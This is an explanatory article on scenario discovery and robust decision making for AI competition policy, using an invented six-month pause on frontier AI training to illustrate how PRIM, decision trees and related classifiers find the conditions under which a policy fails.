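# Scenario discovery for AI competition policies: finding the conditions under which they fail

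## AI competition policies and the search for their failures

Scenario discovery is a method for finding the conditions under which a policy fails. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times under different assumptions about the future, then use a classification algorithm to find a few simple conditions that distinguish the runs in which the policy failed. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals. The method developed in water and climate planning, but in principle it could also help governments that compete over advanced artificial intelligence.

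A country that is ahead of its only serious rival in AI might consider pausing the training of its most capable systems for six months. The pause would give its researchers time to work on safety, but the country might lose some or all of its lead. Under what conditions would it regret pausing?

Such a pause is one example of an AI competition policy, which is how a government chooses to act towards a rival in developing advanced AI. A government might instead accelerate its own development, agree on limits with the rival, or threaten to sabotage the rival's projects.

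### What the country does not know

Three unknowns matter most for the pause. Lead persistence is how long the country ahead in AI stays ahead, given what both sides do. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from automating its own research to far exceeding human ability, which could take weeks or years. Rival intent is what the rival would do in response to a policy, for example match a pause or exploit it. Intent is a more awkward uncertainty than rainfall is in reservoir planning, because the rival's response depends on the policy itself and the rival may have good reasons to hide it.

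The unknowns interact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lead is nine months and the pause lasts six. If the rival matches the pause in full, the lead is still nine months when work resumes. If the rival keeps working, the lead shrinks to three months. If the rival keeps working and copying closes another half a month of the gap each month, the lead is gone by the end of the pause.

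The value of a three-month lead then depends on takeoff speed. If takeoff lasts one month, a country three months ahead can finish it before its rival begins, and a country that has lost its lead may see its rival do the same. If takeoff lasts two years, both countries go through most of it at the same time, so being a few months ahead or behind matters less. Whether an unmatched pause is tolerable or ruinous may therefore depend on a combination of circumstances rather than on any single unknown.

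### Deep uncertainty and the trouble with a best guess

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. The pause involves all three problems, since there is no accepted model of an AI race, forecasters disagree widely about takeoff, and officials who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much of the lead to give up for a given gain in safety.

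The usual way to choose a policy is to settle on the most likely future and pick the policy that does best in it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls this "predict-then-act" and describes two ways it goes wrong. The parties may deadlock because they cannot agree on the assumptions, or they may commit to a plan that fails when events depart from the forecast.

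A best guess can also describe a future that nobody expects. Suppose half of a government's analysts think the rival would match the pause and half think it would carry on. Averaging their views gives a rival that stops for three months, which leaves the lead at six months and makes the pause look fairly safe. Neither group expects a three-month stop, and the average hides the only dangerous case, in which the rival carries on.

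A more careful analyst would keep both cases and assign a probability to each. This is an improvement, but it works less well when some of the probabilities rest on very little evidence. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compares methods for deciding whether the Port of Los Angeles should harden its facilities against rising seas at the next upgrade. The decision depended on estimates in which scientists had low confidence, such as those for abrupt changes in land ice. A full probabilistic analysis did not distinguish these from well-understood estimates and so tended towards overconfidence, while robust decision making kept the two separate. Any estimate of the chance that a rival government would match a pause surely also deserves low confidence.

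*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. It recommends treating them as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around", because the uncertainty may not resolve before governments have to act. On that view, a forecast is still useful for setting the range of futures to test policies against, but the choice of policy does not depend on the forecast being right.

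### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) stress-tests policies over many plausible futures instead of optimising for one forecast. Lempert (2025), one of its founders, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it aims for better decisions rather than better predictions. A practical reason for this, according to *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, is that improving a model's predictions often means making the model more complicated, and each added part brings more uncertain factors.

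1. Frame the decision. Officials and analysts write down the policies on the table, the uncertain inputs with a plausible range for each, the outcomes they care about, and a model that connects them. They also agree a failure threshold, the outcome level below which a run counts as a failure of the policy.
2. Run the model over many futures. A computer draws thousands of combinations of the uncertain inputs and works out where each policy leads under each combination.
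3. Find the vulnerabilities. An algorithm looks for simple conditions that mark off the failing runs. This step is scenario discovery, and a common choice of algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which shrinks a box around the failures one thin slice at a time.
4. Compare and revise the policies. If the pause fails mainly where the lead is short and the rival carries on, officials might try a pause that lapses after two months unless the rival joins in. The revised policy then goes through the model again.

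In symbols, let $f(p,x)$ be the outcome that the model gives for policy $p$ in future $x$, where $x$ holds one value for each uncertain input, and let $\tau$ be the failure threshold. The futures in which the policy fails form the set

$$F_p = \{x : f(p,x) < \tau\},$$

and scenario discovery looks for a short description of $F_p$.

The question about the pause calls for a slightly different test. In some futures every policy ends badly, and there the country would have no reason to regret the pause in particular. Regret compares the pause with the best policy available in the same future:

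$$\text{regret}(p,x) = \max_{q} f(q,x) - f(p,x).$$

A run then counts as a failure when the regret exceeds a limit the officials have set. The two tests can pick out quite different futures, so the choice between them belongs in the first step.

Officials who weigh safety and leadership differently can each set their own threshold and apply it to the same runs, which at least shows them whether their disagreement changes the answer. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, regards this kind of joint deliberation as a way to repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. Uptake has been patchy even in climate planning, though. *Lost in Projection*, a study of climate risk assessments, found only two that showed how to carry deep uncertainty through to adaptation decisions.

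### Runs as experiments

Exploratory modelling uses a model to run "if-then" experiments, which work out what follows if certain assumptions hold. No single run is meant as a prediction. A model can be useful in this way without a record of accurate prediction, although it needs to get the main mechanisms roughly right.

It follows that the share of runs that fail is not the probability that the policy will fail. The invented pause shows why. Let $L$ be the lead in months before the pause, let $m$ be the fraction of the pause that the rival matches, and leave copying aside. When work resumes, the lead is

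$$L - 6(1-m).$$

Suppose the country counts anything under three months as a failure. An analyst who draws $m$ evenly between 0 and 1, and $L$ evenly between 3 and 9 months, will see about half of the runs fail. A colleague who instead draws $L$ evenly between 3 and 21 months will see about one in six fail. Their results differ only because they chose different ranges of leads for the same model and policy, and neither has learned how likely a short lead is.

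In both sets of runs, the pause fails under the same condition, $L < 3 + 6(1-m)$. Against a rival that ignores it, the pause fails if the lead is shorter than nine months. Scenario discovery aims to find such conditions in models too complicated for anyone to read them directly from an equation.

Officials who learn that the pause fails against an unyielding rival when the lead is under nine months must still judge how likely they are to be in that position. In RDM, they make this judgement after the analysis, when it concerns one or two specific conditions instead of the whole future. However many runs the analysts do, the search can find only failures that the model can produce. If nothing in the model allows the rival to steal the paused system, theft will not appear among the reasons for regret.

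### From California's water to AI

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method in the 2000s. Planners had traditionally picked scenarios by qualitative judgement. In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006) observed that there was no systematic, general way to find robust strategies with the range of models and data that decision-makers often have, and proposed robust decision making (RDM) to provide one. Groves and Lempert (2007) then studied water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. They ran simulation models many times and used statistics on the results to identify the scenarios that mattered most to the decision. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed the procedure under the name scenario discovery.

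Scenario discovery has so far only been proposed for AI governance. In 2023 Max Reddel published *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a pair of articles for AI governance researchers. He suggested an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators and the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would use it to find the futures in which policies do badly, search for better policies, and test those across tens of thousands of futures. Reddel sketched applications to fairness between demographic groups and to existential risk from AI, but called them very rough and preliminary. He did not report results from a working model.

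The gap remained three years later. In June 2026, an advocate of the approach proposed building such a model for AI governance think tanks, and reported having seen much scenario modelling and many probabilistic forecasts but no computational exploratory modelling. This is one person's impression, not a systematic review, but published work up to October 2026 seems to support it, as no study appears to have run scenario discovery on a model of competition over advanced AI. Mengesha's paper, from March 2026, recommends RDM for thinking about frontier AI policy, but its concrete proposal is a registry where AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies would file their planned responses to a library of scenarios. The proposal does not involve simulating a race.

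### The nearest existing work

Much of the stress-testing of AI policy relies on exercises with human players. Girven reports that a RAND team ran 52 two-hour crisis exercises in about a year, each on one of nine AGI scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of ten such exercises, in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 role-playing games about AI races. Human players can think like rivals, which is hard to program, but exercises with them are slow. Testing every combination of five settings each for lead persistence, takeoff speed and rival intent would take 125 sessions, more than twice as many as the RAND team ran.

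Written scenarios have a similar limit, since they can show that a policy fails in some future but not where failure begins or which details of the story it depends on. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by writing out a detailed future and checking what the policy does in it. In one example, strict liability for AI developers may prevent some risky early releases but does not affect how the story ends. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five futures for the same purpose, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. Such robustness is also the aim of RDM, and a large set of model runs could test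 whether a given measure achieves it.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines good solutions to find better ones, to pick sets of policies that lay people would expect to reduce harm at acceptable cost. It searches for the best policies rather than the conditions under which a given policy fails, and it does not address AI races.

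*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, is closer to a search for failures. It includes short simulations of seven governance scenarios, in which language models play the actors, to check which link in the governance chain breaks. The simulated failure matched the expected one in four of the seven scenarios, which is compatible with chance.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play simplified AI races. The models differed in how they responded to risk and to opponents, and they could play differently when an equivalent game was presented in another form. The findings are exploratory, but they are a reason for caution about using a language model to stand in for a rival government. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is the closest in subject. It applies a protocol for making assumptions explicit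 to the choice between proceeding with superintelligence and pausing or constraining its development. Scenario discovery would test thousands of variations of such assumptions.

The evidence therefore comes from separate lines of research, which nobody has yet combined. Researchers have tested scenario discovery algorithms on problems with known answers, and planners have used them for rivers and coastlines, which do not respond strategically to a plan. Theorists have built formal models of the AI race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, developers who skip safety precautions avoid a cost $c$ and move faster by a factor $s > 1$, but may lose all their gains to a disaster. Other researchers measure and forecast AI leads and the pace of AI progress, or study how rival governments behave. To say with any confidence when a six-month pause would fail, someone would have to set a race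 model's parameter ranges from those measurements, run the model, and apply scenario discovery to the results.

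## How PRIM finds the conditions of failure

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run of the model and cuts it down until most of the runs left inside are failures. The limits of the remaining box are the conditions under which the policy fails. Friedman and Fisher (1999) developed the method in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* to find simple rules for which inputs in scientific and commercial databases go with an unusually high or low output. In scenario discovery, the output is whether the policy failed in a run, so PRIM searches for ranges of inputs where failures are concentrated.

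### The runs and their labels

The six-month pause can serve as an example again, with invented numbers throughout. Suppose three inputs are uncertain:

- $L$, the country's lead when the pause begins, is between 0 and 12 months.
- $r$, the share of full speed at which the rival keeps working during the pause, is between 0 and 1. A rival that matches the pause in full has $r = 0$, and a rival that ignores it has $r = 1$.
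- $T$, the length of takeoff, is between 0 and 60 months.

The lead at the end of the pause is then $L - 6r$. The pause counts as a failure if the rival is ahead by then and takeoff is fast, which here means under 24 months:

$$L < 6r \quad \text{and} \quad T < 24.$$

The algorithm receives only the runs, not this rule. The analyst must first choose each run's inputs. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, explain that under deep uncertainty analysts usually draw each input uniformly from its range, because the parties have not agreed on a distribution. A regular grid would cover the ranges evenly, but it soon becomes too large. Five settings for each of nine inputs require almost two million runs.

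Latin hypercube sampling covers each input's range evenly with relatively few runs. For 1,000 runs, it divides the range of each input into 1,000 equal intervals, draws one value from each interval, and combines the values of the different inputs at random. If one input is a lead of 0 to 12 months, its 1,000 values are spread evenly across that range, whereas plain random draws might include few short leads.

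The model computes an outcome for each combination, and the analyst labels the run 1 if the outcome falls below the failure threshold and 0 otherwise. In the example, the rival ends up ahead in 25% of all combinations of $L$ and $r$, and takeoff is shorter than 24 months in 40% of runs. The pause therefore fails in 10% of runs, or about 100 out of 1,000.

### Peeling

At each step, PRIM removes a fixed fraction of the remaining runs, called the peeling fraction ($\alpha$). It can cut from the top or the bottom of a numerical input's range, so three numerical inputs give six possible cuts. In its simplest form, the algorithm makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs.

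The table shows this choice for the first step of the example with a peeling fraction of 10%. The figures are averages for a sample of 1,000 runs.

| Slice removed | Failing runs lost, out of 100 | Failures among the 900 runs left |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ above 54 months | 0 | 11.1% |
| $L$ above 10.8 months | 0 | 11.1% |
| $r$ below 0.1 | 1 | 11.0% |
| $r$ above 0.9 | 19 | 9.0% |
| $T$ below 6 months | 25 | 8.3% |
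| $L$ below 1.2 months | 36 | 7.1% |

Cutting off the slowest takeoffs is as good as cutting off the longest leads, because the pause never fails in either slice. The algorithm makes one of these cuts and repeats the comparison on the remaining 900 runs. With a very large sample, the first fourteen cuts would all come from the top of $T$ or the top of $L$. They would lose no failures and would raise the share of failures in the box from 10% to about 44%. Every cut after that would lose some failures.

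The slice with $r$ below 0.1 contains one failing run on average, but in more than a third of random samples of this size it would contain none, and PRIM might then cut it first. This would do little harm, because the slice is thin and PRIM can still remove the slices from $T$ and $L$ at the next step.

PRIM is called "patient" because it tolerates small mistakes. Friedman and Fisher contrast this strategy with the greedy strategies of most rule-finding methods, which take the largest immediate gain. An algorithm that halves the data at every step has fewer than 50 of 1,000 runs left after five steps. PRIM takes 29 steps to get there with a peeling fraction of 10% and 59 with a fraction of 5%, the default in *prim*, which is part of EMA Workbench, a Python package for exploratory modelling.

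Patience uses up data, however. Arzamasov and Böhm show that after $j$ cuts of a sample of $N$ runs, the next slice contains only

$$n = \alpha(1-\alpha)^j N$$

runs. With 1,000 runs and a fraction of 5%, that is 50 runs for the first slice but about 11 after thirty cuts. If half of the runs in such a slice would fail in the long run, the share among 11 of them has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The late cuts may therefore depend on luck, and two samples from the same model can lead to different boxes. A race model that takes hours per run would be badly exposed to this problem.

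PRIM stops when the box holds a minimum share of all runs, which is 5% by default in the EMA Workbench. Arzamasov and Böhm also set some runs aside to test the boxes. They choose each cut using the remaining runs, measure the share of failures in each box using the runs set aside, and discard the boxes that come after the one with the highest share.

### Inputs that are not numbers

Some inputs to an AI race model would be categories. A modeller might give the rival three possible responses to a pause: match it, ignore it, or exploit it by stealing the paused system. PRIM can remove a whole category, but this removes far more runs than cutting a thin slice from a numerical input, which distorts the comparison between the two.

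Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs fail. A rival matches the pause in 333 runs, and 20 of those fail. Removing those 333 runs raises the share of failures to 12%, while removing 50 runs with slow takeoffs and no failures raises it only to 10.5%. The simplest rule, which picks the cut that leaves the highest share of failures, would remove the runs with a matching rival and lose a fifth of the failures in one step, although the other cut raises the share more per run removed.

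Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested a correction that Friedman and Fisher had suggested. Let $\bar{y}_B$ be the share of failures in the current box $B$, let $n_B$ be the number of runs in it, and let $B-b$ be what remains after removing slice $b$. The simplest rule picks the slice with the largest $\bar{y}_{B-b}$. The corrected rule picks the slice with the largest

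$$\frac{\bar{y}_{B-b} - \bar{y}_B}{n_B - n_{B-b}},$$

which is the gain per run removed. On data from three earlier studies, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that such corrected rules gave better descriptions of the runs of interest. The EMA Workbench uses this one by default.

### Pasting and the search for a second box

Each cut is the best one available when PRIM makes it, but some turn out to be tighter than necessary once other limits are in place. PRIM then reverses the process in a step called pasting, adding thin slices back to the box as long as the share of failures inside it does not fall.

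For instance, peeling might end in the box $T < 20$, $L < 3$, $r > 0.5$. Every run in this box is a failure, and the box contains about 42% of all failures. Pasting can then extend the limit on takeoff to 24 months, which adds only failing runs and raises the share to 50%. Pasting often matters less than it does here. Arzamasov and Böhm left it out of their main experiments and report that the omission did not significantly affect their results.

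One box rarely contains all the failures. The analyst can set aside the runs the box has captured and start again with the rest, a stage that Uncertain Futures, an online guide, calls covering. The EMA Workbench can either delete the captured runs or keep them and relabel them as successes.

Removing captured runs and relabelling them as successes give different results when a second box overlaps the first. Suppose the first box is $T < 24$, $L < 3$, $r > 0.5$, and the analyst considers extending it to $L < 4.5$. In the larger box, 75% of runs are failures if the captured runs have been removed, but only 25% are if those runs remain as successes. Relabelling therefore makes PRIM less likely to describe the same failures twice, which is useful if each box is to become a separate scenario for officials to discuss.

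### Which box to choose

Peeling produces a whole series of boxes, from the one that contains every run to the last and smallest. Analysts compare them by coverage and density. Let $X$ be the set of all runs, $X_F$ the runs that fail, and $B$ the box, or several boxes taken together. The definitions, which ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, set out for any rule-finding algorithm, are

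$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X_F \cap B|}{|X_F|}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{|X_F \cap B|}{|X \cap B|}.$$

Coverage is the share of all failing runs that lie inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. In machine learning, these measures are called recall and precision.

The next table gives exact values for five boxes in the invented example. The values come from the geometry of the failure rule, not from a PRIM run.

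| Conditions | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $T < 24$ | 25% | 100% |
| $T < 24$, $L < 6$ | 50% | 100% |
| $T < 24$, $L < 3$ | 75% | 75% |
| $T < 24$, $L < 4.5$, $r > 0.5$ | 91.7% | 68.75% |
| $T < 24$, $L < 3$, $r > 0.5$ | 100% | 50% |

Density rises down the table, and coverage falls from the third row on. A government that considers a lost lead catastrophic might prefer the conditions $T < 24$ and $L < 6$. Half of the runs in that box are false alarms, but the pause never fails outside it, so a country with a lead of more than six months could rule out this kind of failure. A government that needs a strong reason to abandon an agreed pause might prefer $T < 24$, $L < 3$ and $r > 0.5$, where the pause always fails, and accept that half of the failures happen outside that box.

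The two measures can be combined in a single score, such as the f-score, which ter Horst and colleagues mention. In its usual form, it is the harmonic mean of coverage and density. The box with $L < 4.5$ and $r > 0.5$ has the highest f-score of the five, 0.79. But the box that contains every failure and the box that contains only failures both score 0.67, even though they would lead a government to do quite different things.

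Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, points out that the measures trade off against each other and that "no all-purpose objective function exists". A person therefore has to choose the box. He describes PRIM as interactive by design, since it produces many boxes and gives the user information for choosing among them. The slides for *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) propose a wider search, using an evolutionary algorithm to find boxes that do well on several measures at once. The analyst would then have better boxes to choose from, but would still have to make the choice.

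Interpretability, the third consideration, has no agreed definition. Analysts usually measure it by counting the inputs that a box restricts, assuming that shorter rules are easier to understand. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice from the scenario-planning literature to use no more than three or four regions, each built around two or three uncertainties. But a count is a crude measure, because officials may find three conditions on familiar quantities easier to use than one condition on an obscure model parameter.

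EMA Workbench's tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows the trade-off in the 882 runs that Bryant and Lempert used to demonstrate scenario discovery in 2010. The policy was a target of getting 25% of American electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and it was unacceptably expensive in 89 of the runs. PRIM's last box contained only failures, but it had a coverage of only 51% and restricted six of the nine inputs. Like Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial goes back to an earlier box, with a density of 77%, a coverage of 75% and four restricted inputs.

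Density depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so, like the overall share of failing runs, it is not a probability of failure. In the pause example, the box $T < 24$, $L < 3$ has a density of 75% when $r$ runs from 0 to 1, but 100% if the analyst assumes the rival will keep working at half speed or more.

### Boundaries that no box can follow

No box, including these five, can be both complete and free of false alarms. Among the runs with a fast takeoff, the pause fails where $L < 6r$. On a chart with $L$ on one axis and $r$ on the other, these runs fill a triangle with a slanted long side. Each limit of a box applies to only one input, so the box's sides are parallel to the axes. The box must therefore either include runs outside the triangle or miss some inside it.

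A short calculation shows how much this costs. A box that stays inside the triangle can extend to a lead of $a$ months only if $r$ is at least $a/6$. Its area on the chart is

$$a\left(1 - \frac{a}{6}\right),$$

which is largest at $a = 3$, where it equals 1.5. The triangle has an area of 3. Any box without false alarms therefore misses at least half of the failures, and $T < 24$, $L < 3$, $r > 0.5$ is the best of them.

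Adding boxes raises the share of failures covered only slowly. The first box leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape, and the best box in each again fills half of it. Three boxes without false alarms therefore cover 75% of the failures, and seven cover 87.5%. The boxes form a staircase along the slanted line. An official who received seven scenarios would have trouble seeing that they all describe one simple fact, which is that the rival overtakes the country during the pause.

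The remedy in this case is to give PRIM a better input. If the analyst computes $M = L - 6r$, the lead that remains when the pause ends, and adds it to the data, the box

$$M < 0, \quad T < 24$$

has a density and a coverage of 100%. It is also easier to explain than any of the five boxes in the table.

Finding such an input requires some understanding of the problem, or a look at the data. A chart of the failing runs would show the triangle at once, and a university lecture called *Scenario discovery* (2025) notes that simple visual analysis can be effective on its own. With nine or twenty inputs, there are many more charts to check. Some algorithms search for useful combinations automatically, by rotating the axes or making slanted cuts, but they may return a weighted sum that has no clear meaning. Ter Horst and colleagues give an invented example that compares a weighted sum of GDP growth,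 fuel price and investment risk with a threshold of 2.5.

A derived input is also harder to use in planning. Officials deciding whether to pause can try to estimate $L$ beforehand, but $M$ depends on what the rival does afterwards, so they would still need to know which combinations of lead and rival effort make $M$ negative.

Realistic models rarely have a boundary as sharp as this one. Ter Horst and colleagues list several reasons, including chance events inside the model and tipping points where a tiny change in an input reverses the outcome. Failures and successes then mix in a zone around the boundary, so even the right derived input would fall short of 100%.

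### Checking that a box is not an accident

PRIM tests many cuts and keeps the ones that look best in the sample, so some of the limits may reflect chance. Analysts commonly use two checks for this.

The resampling test reruns PRIM on random subsets of the data. By default, the EMA Workbench draws ten samples, each with half of the runs, and in each sample finds the box closest to the original in coverage or density. It then counts how many of these boxes restrict each input. In the renewable energy data, the supply of biomass, the elasticity of demand and the backstop price of biomass were restricted in all ten samples. The cost of cellulosic fuel was restricted in nine, two other inputs in two each, and the remaining three in none.

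The quasi-p-value tests one limit at a time. The analyst removes the limit, notes the density $p_0$ of the larger box that results, and asks how likely it is that a random selection of runs from that larger box would contain as many failures as the original box does. For a box with $n$ runs and $k$ failures, this is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i} (1-p_0)^{n-i}.$$

In 1,000 runs of the pause example, the box $T < 24$, $L < 3$, $r > 0.5$ contains about 50 runs, all of them failures. Without the limit on $r$, the rival's effort, the density would be 75%. If that limit had no effect, the chance of all 50 runs failing would be $0.75^{50}$, or about 6 in 10 million, so the limit belongs in the rule.

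In the renewable energy box, the limit on the cost of cellulosic fuel had weaker support than the others. With all four limits, the box contained 87 runs, of which 67 (77%) were failures. Without that limit, density falls to 71.6%, so one would expect about 62 failures among 87 runs by chance. The probability of 67 or more is about 16%, so the tutorial drops the limit. Coverage rises slightly to 76%, and the rule is left with three conditions.

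The two checks gave conflicting results for that limit, which had appeared in nine of the ten samples. The samples all came from the same 882 runs, and any two shared many runs, so an accidental pattern in the full data could easily have reappeared in most samples. A high score in the resampling test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. New runs of the model would be a better check where they are feasible.

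It is called a quasi-p-value for a similar reason. An ordinary significance test assumes the analyst chose the limit before looking at the data, but PRIM found it by searching the same runs for the cut that worked best. The true probability of getting such a result by chance is therefore higher than the formula gives. The difference hardly matters for a value of 6 in 10 million, but it would for one such as 3%.

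After removing the 95 runs in the simplified box, the tutorial looks for a second box among the remaining 787 runs, which include 21 failures. The highest value PRIM could reach was 0.35, and the requirement was 0.8. (The tutorial calls this value coverage, but the package's reference page defines the requirement in terms of density.) The remaining failures were too scattered for a simple rule. About a quarter of the expensive outcomes in that study therefore fall outside any box, and a report that gave only the three conditions would leave them out.

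Both checks concern only the sample, so a mistaken rule from a mistaken race model could pass them every time.

### Moving the failure threshold

So far the pause has counted as a failure when the rival ends up ahead and takeoff is fast. Officials could reasonably choose a different threshold for the rival's position. Some might accept falling up to three months behind if the safety work was worth it, while others might want to keep a lead of at least three months. The table shows how these two alternatives affect two of the boxes, with the limit on takeoff unchanged.

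| The pause fails, given a fast takeoff, if | Share of all runs that fail | $T < 24$, $L < 3$: density / coverage | $T < 24$, $L < 3$, $r > 0.5$: density / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rival ends more than 3 months ahead | 2.5% | 25% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| the rival ends ahead | 10% | 75% / 75% | 100% / 50% |
| the country's lead ends under 3 months | 20% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 25% |

Every row uses the same model and runs, but the explanation of failure changes with the threshold. Under the most tolerant threshold, the pause fails only if the rival keeps working at more than half speed, so a rule that left out the rival's effort would be missing a necessary condition. Under the strictest, the pause fails whenever the country starts with a lead of less than three months, whatever the rival does, and adding a condition on $r$ only halves the coverage. Two officials could therefore argue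 about whether the rival's intentions matter when they actually disagree about how much of a lead the country needs.

One precaution is to repeat the search with several thresholds and see which conditions appear each time. According to RDocumentation, Bryant's R package for PRIM, sdtoolkit, includes a function for exploring different outputs and possible thresholds before the search begins. In the pause example, a fast takeoff and a short lead appear under all three thresholds, although the cutoff for a short lead ranges from three to nine months.

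Officials find it harder to agree on a single threshold when they care about several outcomes, such as the remaining lead, the safety of the eventual system and the risk of conflict. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* describes the need for one threshold on one measure as a possible barrier when decision-makers weigh their objectives differently. It proposes a method that considers several outcomes together without requiring agreement on a threshold or weights in advance, and applies it to a simulation of economic growth, energy technology and carbon emissions. For an AI pause, such a method might separate futures in which the country loses its lead but gains a safer system from those in which it loses the lead and gains nothing. A threshold on the lead alone would label both as the same failure.

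## Other classification methods and tests with known answers

PRIM is the usual choice for scenario discovery, but its boxes cannot follow slanted boundaries and its last cuts are based on very few runs. It also sorts outcomes into only two groups, failures and successes. Researchers have proposed alternatives that address some of these limits, though the resulting rules are sometimes harder to read. Several studies compare the methods on artificial problems, where the researcher sets the rule for which runs fail and can check whether an algorithm recovers it.

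Such a test measures only how well an algorithm describes the data. Suppose that in one race model, a rival working at full speed gains six months on a country that pauses for six months, while in another the rival gains twelve because its AI systems speed up its research. A perfect algorithm would report a critical lead of six months for the first model and twelve for the second, but no test on artificial data could show which model is closer to reality.

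### Decision trees

CART, short for classification and regression trees, divides the runs with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether takeoff lasts less than 24 months. Each question splits a group of runs in two, and the algorithm then looks for the best question within each part. It usually picks the question that most reduces Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share $f_i$ of the runs in a group has outcome $i$, the impurity is

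$$I = 1 - \sum_i f_i^2,$$

which is zero when every run in the group has the same outcome.

In the invented pause example, the pause fails in the tenth of runs where $L < 6r$ and $T < 24$, so the impurity is 0.18 at the start. With a very large sample, CART would build its tree as follows:

1. It splits all the runs at $T = 24$. The average impurity falls to 0.15, because no run with a slower takeoff fails.
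2. It splits the fast takeoffs at $L = 3.8$. Below that lead 68% of the runs fail, and above it 5% do.
3. It splits the fast takeoffs with short leads at $r = 0.39$. Above that level of effort, 92% of the runs fail.

The resulting box, $T < 24$, $L < 3.8$, $r > 0.39$, has a density of 92% and a coverage of 71%, which is as good as a careful analyst could expect from PRIM. The other 29% of the failures are in groups where most runs succeed. CART can capture them only by splitting further, which adds boxes.

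The tree can also change from one sample to the next. In the example, asking first about takeoff reduced the impurity by 0.030, and asking first about the lead would have reduced it by 0.028, so a sample of 1,000 runs could well produce a tree that starts with a different question. Arzamasov and Böhm note that CART's boxes vary a great deal between datasets from the same model, and that the boxes may restrict inputs that have no effect.

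Lempert, Bryant and Bankes first compared CART with PRIM in 2008. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the comparison used four simple geometric shapes, made of tapered and intersecting barrels, in 3 and 10 dimensions. Neither algorithm did better overall. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's summary, PRIM could restrict too many inputs or put two separate regions of failure into one box, although an analyst who inspected the results could often correct this. CART could produce too many boxes to interpret, some of them lopsided. It runs without supervision, but an analyst may have to merge its boxes by hand afterwards.

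### Slanted boundaries

PCA-PRIM, which Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2013, rotates the inputs before it runs PRIM. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out and uses them as new axes. A box aligned with the new axes is tilted relative to the original ones, so it can follow a slanted boundary.

The result depends on how the analyst scales the inputs. Suppose the analyst applies PCA to the failing runs of the pause example. Scaling $L$ and $r$ to vary equally among those runs makes one of the new axes exactly $L - 6r$, the lead that remains when the pause ends. Scaling each input by its full range instead makes the closest axis about $L - 3.6r$, so the box tilts at the wrong angle.

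PCA-PRIM also applies a single rotation to the whole dataset, which does not help if the boundary slants differently in different places. Oblique decision trees work like CART, but each split compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, so the angle can change from one split to the next.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared an oblique tree called HHCART(D) with PRIM, CART and PCA-PRIM on two shapes: a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and a barbell (two circles joined by a narrow bar). Each dataset had 10,000 points. To make the boundaries fuzzy, ter Horst relabelled some points outside each shape as inside, with a probability that fell with distance from the edge.

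| Method | Rotated rectangle: density / coverage | Regions | Barbell: density / coverage | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 80% / 79% | 1 | 96% / 70% | 2 |
| CART | 84% / 73% | 3 | 86% / 76% | 4 |
| PCA-PRIM | 88% / 87% | 1 | 95% / 69% | 2 |
| HHCART(D) | 84% / 80% | 2 | 79% / 88% | 1 |

On the rectangle, PCA-PRIM matched all four sides, and its scores fell short of 100% only because of the fuzzy edge. The drawback was that its rule had four inequalities, each comparing a weighted sum of both inputs with a threshold. On the barbell, the rotation made the rule harder to read and had no benefit.

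HHCART(D) could in principle have found the rectangle's four sides, but it tried only six angles at each split, and none was guaranteed to match an edge. It also chooses each split without regard to later ones. When ter Horst let the tree grow to eight levels without other limits, it described the rectangle with 16 regions, or 49 when the boundary was fuzzy.

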